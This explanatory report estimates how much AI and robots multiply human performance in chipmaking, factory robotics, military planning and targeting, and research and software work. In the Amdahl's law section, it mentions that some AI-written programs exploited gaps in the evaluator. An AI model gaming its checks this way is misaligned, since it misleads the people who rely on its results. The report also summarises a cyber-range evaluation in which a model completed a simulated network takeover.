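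The ratio of 2.0 compares an expert assisted by an algorithm with the same expert working alone. It is also the best of 15 combinations of algorithm and handover point, and a real factory wouldn't know in advance when to hand over. The expert's narrower range helped a great deal, since a random recipe within it was 90 times as likely to succeed. However, the pricing put the algorithms at a disadvantage, because they submitted one recipe at a time, at $2,000 each, while the engineers submitted about four at a time, at about $1,250 each.

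Engineers may also find it hard to let an algorithm work without intervening. The engineers changed only one or two settings in 95% of their tests, to see what each change did. The algorithms changed many settings at once, gave no explanation, and ran some tests that looked like steps backwards. Kanarik and colleagues warn that intervening at such a moment could raise the cost.

These algorithms began with no knowledge of chemistry or physics. Kanarik and colleagues expected that building in such knowledge would allow earlier handovers. A current language model might supply some of it, since its training data includes a good deal of text about etching, but measuring how much that helps would require a similar contest.

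In a newer experiment, knowledge passed the other way, from an algorithm to a person. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* describes an algorithm that chose the settings for growing thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor. The researchers extracted a rule from its results, and a person then followed the rule without any algorithm, adjusting the temperature, power and two gas flows one at a time. After 58 runs, the person's film was nearly as good as the algorithm's best. This wasn't a fair comparison, because the person started with a strategy that came from the algorithm's work, but it suggests that engineers can sometimes learn from an algorithm instead of handing the work over to it.

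AI can also speed up the simulations that engineers use to plan a process. *EPreNet* presents a neural network that speeds up predictions of the shape an etch will produce. Google DeepMind reports that Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to get a "multi-fold" speedup in its lithography software, which simulates how circuit patterns form on a wafer. Substrate can now run much larger simulations, though faster simulations don't make the factory's machines run faster. Google DeepMind gives no exact figure for the speedup and doesn't say how well people had optimised the earlier code, so it is not a performance ratio against an expert.

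### How fast are general-purpose robots?

Humanoid robots are the main attempt to build a machine that can do many kinds of factory work. They can walk between workstations designed for people, whereas most industrial robots are arms fixed in one place.

| Robot and task | Speed or output relative to people | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Aitu prototype, feeding cloth to a sewing machine | 0.2 to 0.3 | Its maker |
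| UBTech Walker S2, stacking boxes or checking quality | 0.3 to 0.5 | Its maker |
| Figure robot, moving car parts into trolleys | Below 1, no figure given | BMW, the customer |
| Figure 03, placing parcels on a conveyor belt | 0.985 over ten hours | Its maker, on a public livestream |

The Walker S2, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company UBTech, reaches 30% to 50% of human productivity, and only on certain tasks, according to Infostart's *Csalódást okoztak a humanoid robotok, de tömegével gyártják őket* (2026). Jacobs notes in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that a person also has to change the robot's hands when it switches tasks. UBTech wants to reach 80% by 2027.

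Cloth is especially difficult for robots because they distort it if they grip too hard and can't pick it up if they grip too lightly, according to People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026) reports that Aitu's robot took 10 seconds just to move a piece of cloth to the table at a trade show in May 2026. Both companies' figures are rough, but a company has little reason to understate its own robot's speed.

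The American company Figure AI used its Figure 02 robot to load sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 90,000 parts loaded in more than 1,250 hours. The company's requirements and goals were for the robot to load three parts in each 84-second cycle, place them correctly more than 99% of the time, and need no human intervention during a shift. Figure AI doesn't report how often the robot met them.

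The robot loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours. At three parts per cycle, that is 30,000 cycles of about 150 seconds each, well over the required 84 seconds. The robot may have been faster while it was actually loading, because the hours probably include times when the line had stopped or had no parts ready.

It is useful to check robot makers' claims against outside sources. In February 2025, Figure AI's founder said that a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. When Fortune (2025) asked BMW, a spokesperson described a single robot doing one limited task. Assembly Magazine (2025) later reported that the 11-month pilot used two robots in total. According to Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026), the newer Figure 03 has since taken on a harder job at the plant, sorting parts into the order the assembly line needs. According to AutoSpies' *Walking And Talking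 Robots Are Coming To The Factory Floor*, BMW's head of logistics said of the company's humanoids in 2026 that "they're still slower than humans".

The closest result between a humanoid and a person comes from a much simpler task. In May 2026, Figure AI livestreamed a ten-hour contest in which Figure 03 and one of the company's interns picked up parcels and placed them label down on a conveyor belt. The intern handled 12,924 parcels and the robot 12,734, according to *Silicon Valley test pits human against robot* (Choi, 2026).

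The ratio of 0.985 includes the intern's breaks for food, water and the toilet. If these totalled an hour, the intern handled about 1,436 parcels per working hour, and the robot was 0.89 times as fast as the intern. An intern may also be slower than someone who sorts parcels for a living.

Choi gives no error rate for either side. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that Ayanna Howard, a roboticist at Ohio State University, noticed parcels with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that the robot had knocked off the belt. She added that the robot was doing only one small part of a sorting centre's work. techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* reports that the parcels went round in a loop in Figure AI's own building, so the robots handled the same ones repeatedly.

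A robot in China may be faster at a similar task. *大小形状全随机！机器人挑战1小时分拣1248件，最终干了1816件！* (陈, 2026) reports that it sorted 1,816 parcels of random shapes and sizes in an hour, against a target of 1,248. That is 1.4 times the intern's hourly average, but the parcels and rules were different, and the robot's test lasted only one hour, compared with ten for the intern.

### Slower robots that work longer

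A robot can be slower than a person and still produce more in a day. A robot working 20 hours a day at half human speed does 10 hours' worth of human work, 1.25 times what a person does in an 8-hour shift. Over the same 20 hours, it would do only 6 hours' worth at 30% of human speed, but 16 hours' worth, or two full shifts, at 80%. An analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets told the Financial Times that 80% might be enough because robots need no breaks or holidays.

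If the factory already runs 24 hours a day with three shifts of people, the half-speed robot produces only 0.42 times as much as they do. On an assembly line, a slow robot can also delay every station after it, so the factory might need two robots to replace one person.

Recharging also reduces each robot's output. In Figure AI's demonstration, four robots shared the work, and another took over whenever one left to recharge. Over 110 hours they handled more than 130,000 parcels, or about 28,000 a day. Each robot therefore averaged roughly 7,100 a day, just over half of what the intern managed in ten hours. Figure AI may not have needed all four, but output per robot matters because a buyer pays for each robot rather than each workstation.

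### Machines built for one task

Fixed automation has reached much higher ratios with little or no AI. A machine that mounts components on circuit boards can place tens of thousands an hour. If a person places one component every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, a machine that places 36,000 is 100 times as fast. It can work at this speed because engineers have arranged the task around it, so that every component arrives on a reel in a known position, whereas a humanoid robot has to work in a space arranged for people.

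At BMW's plant, the humanoid robot Figure 02 loaded metal parts, then a conventional robot arm welded them and passed them to the main line. According to Infostart, China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and most of China's were also conventional machines such as arms.

Some newer robots are built for one task but can handle more variation. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from trailers and shipping containers. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) reports that they now handle about 800,000 a week. These are the company's figures, and they don't give a speed ratio without the number of robots and a human unloading rate. But the robots work in paying customers' warehouses, so the figures are better evidence of practical value than a livestream from the maker's own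 building.

### How much could AI and robots multiply industrial output?

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate what might happen if AI became good enough to direct factories and control robots. They describe their work as a rough research note. In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but wear cameras and microphones so that an AI can advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains:

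| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Average workers perform like the best | About 2 times |
| Average firms perform like the best | About 3 times |
| People who did office work move to manual work | About 2 times |
| Total | About 10 times |

The last factor comes from having more workers, so the gain per worker is only about sixfold. Even this may double-count some of the gain, because the best firms probably also employ better workers. Machine time also limits the gain. If a worker and a machine each take 30 seconds of a one-minute cycle, doubling the worker's speed raises output by only a third.

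Another objection is that the estimate may be too low. Commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong, a reader relayed David Manheim's concern that Davidson and Hadshar assume workers' productivity follows a bell curve. If a few workers are many times better than average, the gain from copying them could be much larger. Benjamin Todd, who has written about how fast robot production could grow, replied that the studies he had seen normally do find a bell curve.

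In the second stage, robots replace workers and build more robots, along with the factories and machines needed to make them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long the number of robots would take to double, assuming today's physical technology but AI that can control robots as well as people control their bodies.

Their first method uses data on American manufacturing, which added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that value went into more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They think better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less.

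The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in 5 months. They lengthen the estimate to one or two years because doubling the number of robots every 5 months would mean building new factories in weeks instead of the usual one to two years. Removing the cost of human mental work shortens the estimate to about a year.

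Today's humanoids fall far short of these assumptions. The half-speed robot that works 20 hours a day does 1.25 times as much work as a person rather than 6 times, which would be worth $50,000 a year. It would take two years to pay for itself, not counting maintenance, electricity or supervision.

Davidson and Hadshar are unsure of the first doubling time. Their main text puts it at around a year, but their appendix concludes that it is likely to be "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) also uses data on American industry and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. This supports the one-year estimate less than an independent finding would, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and another researcher with suggesting their first method.

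Growth could then accelerate, because products usually get cheaper as companies make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year, the first three would take 3 years, the next three 18 months, and the next three 9 months. After 18 doublings, in just under 6 years, there would be about 260,000 times as many robots, and the next doubling would take less than a week. Davidson and Hadshar consider doubling times of days or weeks possible because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

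This calculation depends on every part of the supply chain speeding up together. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a single type of equipment could hold back the rest if its cost fell slowly and nothing could replace it. For example, if a new chip factory took three years to build, robot production couldn't keep doubling every year once existing chip factories were at full capacity, unless each robot needed fewer chips. Better planning also can't remove some delays, such as the four weeks or so that concrete normally takes to reach its design strength.

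Materials could also run short. Davidson and Hadshar reply that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or improved their mining. But past economies took decades to double, which left much more time to open new mines than doubling in one year would. Their answer on construction time is stronger. Companies could at first convert existing factories to make robots, as long as they were willing to make less of something else. They would need new factories only later, when robots might have made building cheaper.

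## How large an advantage does AI give in military tasks?

Published ratios for military tasks range from about 0.7, for recognising objects in images, to about 400, for the speed of writing attack plans. The largest ratios come from exercises that the US Air Force scored itself, and some of the quickly written plans would not have worked. None of these ratios measures an advantage in battle, where the enemy reacts and ammunition can run out.

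### Dogfights and drone races

In August 2020, the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest between AI programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, from the contractor Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the contest. The Center for Public Integrity reports that the pilot never fired a shot.

Five wins are too few to give a reliable ratio, since a program that wins only 55% of its fights would win five in a row about one time in twenty. The conditions also favoured the program, because the pilot flew with a joystick and a virtual-reality headset while the program had perfect information, as C4ISRNET points out. One of the program's strengths was aiming its guns more accurately at high speed. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the DARPA programme, told Fortune (2020) that the result came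 with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers".

Drone racing has tested AI against human experts with real aircraft rather than in simulators. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes 25 races between an autonomous drone, Swift, and three human champions. Swift won 15, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Its best time was half a second faster than the best human time. A race was three 75-metre laps, which would take about 10 seconds even at a constant 22 metres a second, roughly the top speed on the track, so the speed ratio was at most about 1.05.

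Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots averaged 220, and it took off about 120 milliseconds before them. This head start could account for a quarter of its half-second lead. Swift could also sense its own acceleration, which pilots on the ground can't feel, but its camera refreshed only a quarter as often as theirs. The pilots had a week to practise on the track, and Swift had trained on data from the same track. Swift lost ten races, eight after collisions and two because it was slower.

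A race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 set stricter conditions. Each autonomous drone had a single camera and motion sensors, and could not use outside help to find its position. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report in *MonoRace* that their drone, from Delft University of Technology, beat three world-champion pilots in a knockout tournament. Its best official time was 16.59 seconds. The best time any of the three pilots recorded in other heats was 19.71 seconds, which is 1.19 times as long.

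None of the three pilots who raced the Delft drone finished, and in the final the drone didn't finish either. Human pilots eliminated two other AI teams whose drones failed to finish. Bahnam and colleagues trained several neural networks to fly the drone, and the faster ones crashed more. Their most reliable network succeeded on 88% of its 43 flights but took about 23 seconds, slower than the pilots' best time. An air force that wanted to recover its drones would have to give up some of the speed advantage.

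In the next contest, in January 2026, the human champion, Minchan Kim of South Korea, beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) by five heats to four. TII's drone had set the fastest autonomous lap of the event, according to the organiser's press release, *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (City AM, 2026). But unlike Kim, it couldn't recover after hitting something. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, reports that Kim often let the drone lead early, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. A TII researcher said that unfamiliar lighting or another drone flying nearby could also disturb the TII drone's camera and sensors. When four autonomous drones raced each other that day, only one completed the course cleanly.

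The result doesn't mean that AI got worse, because a different team had built the drone and one heat decided the match. But it does weaken the claim in Bunker and Bunker (2026), *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*, that the 2025 race was an "AlphaGo moment" with implications for future war. Their note came out about three weeks after Kim's victory. The program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and people have not caught up with the leading Go programs since. A racecourse is also much easier than a battlefield, because the gates don't move and nobody tries to jam, deceive or shoot down the drones.

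### Attack plans in seconds

The ratios are much higher for staff work. Since 2025, the US Air Force has tested AI tools for battle managers, who decide which aircraft and weapons should deal with which targets. It calls these experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. A larger experiment in May 2026, called MASH, combined tools from the first three DASH experiments. The table gives the ratios that officials have reported or that follow from their figures.

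| Experiment | What was compared | Ratio to people without the tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Speed of planning | 7 |
| DASH-2 | Speed of recommendations | 16 |
| DASH-2 | Number of options | 30 |
| DASH-2 | Plans per minute | About 400 |
| DASH-3 | Speed of planning | 10, or more than 19 |
| DASH-3 | Share of plans that were valid (best tool) | 2.0 |
| MASH | Tasks completed in the same time | 5 to 6 |

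DASH-2 alone gave ratios of 16, 30 and 400. The highest comes from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). People wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, and AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. The AI tools therefore finished their set about 120 times faster and wrote about 400 times as many plans per minute. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, put the speed gain at only 16-fold. The officials don't explain the difference, but they may have been describing different tools or tasks.

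Accounts of the plans' quality also differ. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all of the AI's plans were viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor would work in the expected weather. The U.S. Air Force press release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, says the tools were about as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the general's measured account with the press release's enthusiasm. The two accounts could both be accurate if people made as many mistakes as the AI.

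Subtle mistakes matter more when there are thousands of plans to check. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If an officer needed one minute to check each solution, checking all the solutions to one problem would take about five hours. The tools can rank their own solutions, but a ranking saves time only if the officer can trust it.

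DASH-3, in September 2025, gave the clearest figures on quality. The Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley), reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The AI systems took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met that standard. The best tool's success rate was twice as high as people's, and its failure rate was 3% rather than 52%, a factor of 17. Ohlund described the tools as "up to 90% faster". If that means up to 90% less time, the speed ratio is at most 10, but the reported times give a ratio of more than 19.

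The human baseline was fairly weak. Ohlund told Breaking Defense, in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), that the organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants used unclassified substitutes for their usual data and had to learn about 20 pages of new material, some of which they forgot or misremembered. Planners working on a familiar problem with their own systems would probably have produced valid plans more than 48% of the time.

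The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up the briefing data and rewritten its text so that the software could use it, and the comparison leaves out that preparation time. It also compares the best result from several tools, 97%, with a typical human result, 48%. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, and Henley doesn't say whether the evaluators knew which ones came from a machine.

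Writing these plans is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that a unit can carry out. If all 13 took equally long, doing one of them instantly would make the whole process only 1.08 times as fast. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The evidence from MASH is one officer's account. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and a week later could do five or six in that time with the tool. By then the team had also practiced for a week, and the developers sat behind the operators and changed the software in response to their comments. In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way.

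A more recent Air Force experiment used a better design, measuring a crew's performance in baseline runs and in runs with the companies' tools. The difference should show what the tools add, unless the crew also improved with practice. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes the experiment but gives no performance figures.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

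The best-known staffing ratio comes from the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to choose targets. It highlights possible targets in satellite images and other data, then passes each request through the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which many consider the most efficient in US military history. The corps needed roughly 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000, a ratio of about 100.

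Probasco's study describes how the military developed Maven, based on interviews and one exercise her team observed. She doesn't give the number of targets, the time per target or the error rate for either group, so readers can't check what "match" means. The 2003 cell was also fighting a war, while the corps showed its performance in exercises. Satellites, networks and ordinary software improved in the twenty years between them. Part of the saving comes from Maven replacing a good deal of manual paperwork, which might not require AI.

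In at least one set of tests, Maven's image recognition identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the corps's analysts, a ratio of 0.71. The saving in staff therefore probably comes from searching more images and passing information on faster, with people correcting the mistakes. Army leaders hope that units using Maven will eventually make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared the work, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

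### Attacks on a simulated network

Computer networks allow more realistic tests, because a simulated network can run the same software as a real one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take control. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

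This is a success rate, so it can't be combined with the 20 hours to give a speed ratio. The 20 hours is also an estimate, not a measured time. At a success rate of 30%, an attacker would need just over three attempts on average for each success. Repeated attempts carried little risk in AISI's simulation, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a defended network, a failed attempt might alert defenders, who could then stop the next one. Stronger models have appeared since, but defenders can use them too.

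### From a task ratio to an advantage in battle

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed two simple models of how numbers and quality combine in a battle. In the first, every unit can see and aim at the enemy, so each side's losses depend on how many enemies are firing at it. Suppose side A has a units, side B has b units, and each of A's units destroys enemies e times as fast as one of B's. The two sides are evenly matched when

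e × a² = b²

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more units. A force whose units are 9 times as effective can therefore match an enemy only 3 times as large.

In the second model, the units fire into an area without seeing individual targets, or fight one at a time. A larger force then loses part of its advantage, since a crowded area is easier to hit and units waiting for a duel can't help. The sides are evenly matched when

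e × a = b

Under this linear law, 9 times the effectiveness offsets 9 times the numbers.

Which law applies can decide who wins. Suppose 100 units fight 400, and each of the 100 is 9 times as effective. Under the square law, the larger force wins with about 265 units left, but under the linear law, the smaller force wins with about 56 left. AI could also change which law applies. If it helped one side find individual targets while the other still had to fire into an area, the first side would gain more than expected from its performance ratio on either task.

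AI's performance ratio on one task is usually much larger than the resulting value of e. Suppose a force takes an hour to find a target, plan an attack, carry it out and check the result, and 19 minutes of that is planning. If AI cuts planning to one minute, the cycle takes 42 minutes, and the force can attack 1.43 times as often. Planning is now 19 times as fast, but under the square law the gain only makes up for being outnumbered 1.2 to 1. If the force has too few missiles to attack more often, e doesn't change.

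The square law also makes quantity more valuable than quality. Tripling the number of drones adds as much strength as making each drone 9 times as effective. AI might therefore affect a long war more by speeding up weapons production than by improving each weapon.

### Does technology decide battles?

Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, argues in *Military Power* (2004) that an army's effectiveness depends mainly on force employment, meaning how it uses its troops and weapons. Lanchester's models instead treat effectiveness as a fixed property of each side. Since 1918, the best armies have survived modern firepower by spreading out, using cover, moving in small groups while other units pin the enemy down with fire, and holding reserves well behind the front. Better weapons devastate an army that can't do these things but have much less effect on one that can.

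Biddle's argument implies that the same AI system would have different ratios against different enemies. If a side has an advantage of 9 against vehicles in the open, and the enemy learns to expose only a third of its vehicles at a time, the advantage falls to 3. Under the square law, the side could then offset an enemy force 1.7 times as large as its own, rather than 3 times. The enemy would not recover the whole difference, because vehicles under cover also fire less.

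His examples all come from before modern AI, and the distinction between technology and skill is less clear for AI than for a tank or a missile. Planning how to combine aircraft, artillery and troops is part of force employment, and DASH tests tools for that kind of planning. An army with poor planners might gain more from such a tool than one with excellent planners. But soldiers still have to carry out the plan under fire, and none of the DASH experiments tested that.

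The enemy will also try to make the AI fail. TII's drone had trouble with lighting and nearby aircraft even when nobody was trying to deceive it. Probasco's interviewees noticed that one of Maven's algorithms became less accurate when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. The corps and its developers worked in 90-day cycles. An enemy that could change its camouflage or decoys every few weeks might stay ahead of them, though faster updates would shrink that advantage.

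The DASH-3 briefing gave each weapon's chance of defeating a given target, and the tools could rely on those numbers. In a war, some of them would be wrong. A tool that wrote 300 plans from the same wrong number could make the same mistake in all of them, while several human planners might at least disagree. DASH-3 tested whether a plan was valid for the scenario, so a score of 97% doesn't mean that 97% of the plans would succeed against an enemy who responded to them.

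### Could the advantage be decisive?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI systems far more capable than people would give a decisive military advantage to whoever had them first. He expects such systems to compress decades of weapons research into a few years. His main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with far more advanced technology destroyed much of Iraq's army and lost very few soldiers.

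Biddle concluded instead that the one-sided result of the same war required both better technology and a badly prepared enemy. In simulations of one of its tank battles, American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis avoided basic mistakes, such as failing to post observers who could warn of an attack, even though the technology was unchanged. Losses also rose when the Americans lost their technological advantages. A country with an AI lead could not count on its enemy being badly prepared.

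Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), also doubt that AI will produce quick, decisive wars. They treat AI as a way to make predictions more easily, and argue that predictions are useful only with good data and human judgement about what to aim for. As predictions become easier to make, data and judgement become more valuable, and an enemy has more reason to attack them. This argument is persuasive for systems like Maven, which depend on people to catch their mistakes, but less so against Aschenbrenner, who expects AI to exercise judgement at least as well as people do.

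The contests and exercises can't settle this disagreement. A drone that flies 1.19 times as fast as a champion's, or a tool that writes valid plans twice as often as tired officers, improves existing forces. But Aschenbrenner's case depends on AI inventing new weapons, and on a rival failing to copy or counter them in time.

A decisive advantage is much harder to achieve against a nuclear rival, because disarming it would require stopping nearly every weapon. Small failure rates compound, so even a 99.9% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would leave about one chance in ten that at least one survived. This assumes that the launchers survive or fail independently. But if the rival found a way to hide one launcher from the attacker's AI, it could use the same method for the rest.

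## How much of a gain on one task survives in the whole project?

A large performance ratio on one task usually becomes a much smaller gain for the whole project, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. Engineers at one software company took ten months to reach the point where they finished about twice as many code changes as before AI, and by then AI was writing about 90% of the changes. Much larger gains would require AI to speed up nearly every part of the work or make some of it unnecessary.

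### Amdahl's law

In the military example, planning became 19 times as fast, but the force could attack only 1.43 times as often because planning was just one part of the cycle. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the general rule. Suppose a project takes 1 unit of time, and a share p of the work becomes s times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − p and the faster part now takes p/s, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

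1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even if s were infinite, the speedup could not exceed 1 / (1 − p). The law also applies to running programs, which is why Google's 23% faster kernel cut training time by only 1%.

To see how much time AI could save in computer systems research, Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley asked 31 PhD students at a US university how they divide their effort among the five stages of a project: defining the problem, building a way to test solutions, designing a solution, evaluating it and writing the paper. They reported spending 21.5% of their effort on designing algorithms and 20.1% on evaluating them. AI search automates these two stages, which together take up roughly 40% of the work. If AI made both instantaneous, the whole project would be about 1.7 times as fast.

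| Design and evaluation | Other three stages | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as fast | Unchanged | 1.56 times as fast |
| 100 times as fast | Unchanged | 1.66 |
| Instantaneous | Unchanged | 1.67 |
| 10 times as fast | 10% slower | 1.43 |
| 10 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 2.94 |
| 10 times as fast | 5 times as fast | 6.25 |

Once design and evaluation are 10 times as fast, raising that to 100 times makes the whole project only about 6% faster. Halving the time the other stages take would make it almost 90% faster.

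Cheng and colleagues assume that AI search makes the other stages neither easier nor harder. But some of their AI-written programs exploited gaps in the evaluator, so researchers who use these tools may have to spend longer building evaluators. The survey is also small and relies on students' estimates of their own time. Professors and company engineers may divide their work differently.

The gain for the whole field would be smaller still. Cheng and colleagues found that just over a third of papers at leading systems, networking and database conferences have a performance-improving algorithm as their main contribution. If those papers took a third of the field's work, and AI made that third 1.67 times as fast, the field would move only 1.15 times as fast.

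### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests merged per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

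Output per developer hardly changed when the company announced the target, and it approached double only in April 2026. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI tools and doubled after roughly nine months of use, so a study that measured only the first month would have missed most of the gain.

The developers who adopted AI early had already been far more productive than their colleagues, so a simple comparison between users and non-users would have exaggerated its effect. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's productivity before and after adoption, and used developers whose AI use hadn't changed to estimate what would have happened anyway. With strict controls for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the ratio was 1.5 rather than 2. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it.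 Stronger models also came out during the study, and He and colleagues could not isolate their effect.

The additional pull requests were larger than before, and more of them added features or fixed bugs, so developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. But a count of code changes is only a proxy for productivity, and doubling it doesn't mean that customers got twice as much useful software.

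The extra code also had to be reviewed. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing more of them than people were. Human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment.

Time spent on review limits how much output can grow when writing gets faster. Suppose developers used to spend 80% of their time writing changes and 20% reviewing their colleagues' changes. If each review took as long as before, output could never exceed five times its old level, because reviewing would then fill the whole day. To double output, developers would spend 40% of the day on review and have to write twice as many changes in the remaining 60%, which means writing 2.7 times as fast. The company avoided much of this limit by giving review work to machines and spending less human effort on it.

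The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did later fixes, so the lighter review did no obvious harm during the study. But there were twice as many changes, so the number of reversals roughly doubled. Some problems could also take longer to appear. For example, if developers no longer understand the code well, they may have trouble changing it a few years later.

The gains were similar for junior and senior developers, but larger in code repositories created since 2022 and barely present in older ones. A company that mostly maintains old software might therefore gain much less. He and his colleagues regard their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average, because this company was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit how much its developers could use the tools.

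Earlier studies found smaller effects. In controlled experiments that He and colleagues cite, developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. In everyday work, results ranged from a 19% slowdown among experienced open-source developers to about 40% more pull requests at Microsoft in the weeks when engineers used AI most. The Microsoft figure may be partly due to engineers using AI more in weeks when they had more code to write. A public-sector study found no significant change.

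These studies used different tools and measures, so their results don't show a trend. But the slow rise at this company fits the history of computers, where large investments between the 1970s and 1990s raised productivity only in companies that also reorganised their work and taught new skills. OpenAI's claim of a year of chip progress in under five months implies a somewhat larger gain, but rests on much less published evidence.

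### When gains multiply

Amdahl's law, as used so far, assumes that a project keeps the same steps. Better planning can remove some of them, and that saving multiplies with any time saved on each remaining step. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the example of an inexperienced programmer whose plan has twice as many steps, each taking twice as long, so the project takes four times as long. By the same arithmetic, an AI that needed half the steps and half the time for each would finish in a quarter of the time. In a large project with several levels of planning, the advantage could grow at each level.

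An old puzzle shows how much a plan can matter. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour. A fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. One way to find how far the fly travels is to calculate the length of each trip and add up the infinite series. It is much easier to notice that the cyclists meet after one hour, so the fly covers 15 miles.

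The same can happen in research. Suppose a project needs 12 experiments, and each takes a week to prepare and a week to run, for a total of 24 weeks. If AI made preparation instant, the project would take 12 weeks, a speedup of 2. If the AI also chose experiments so well that 4 were enough, the project would take 4 weeks, a speedup of 6, even though each experiment would still take a week to run.

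Second Thoughts also points out that something other than intelligence often limits the pace of work. An assembly-line worker can't move faster than the line, and a customer support agent has to wait for the customer to reply. In AI research, training a leading model takes a lot of time and expensive hardware, however clever the researchers are. The essay, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, leaves open whether a superintelligent system would be 3 times or 1,000 times as productive as people at AI development.

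### From faster coding to faster research

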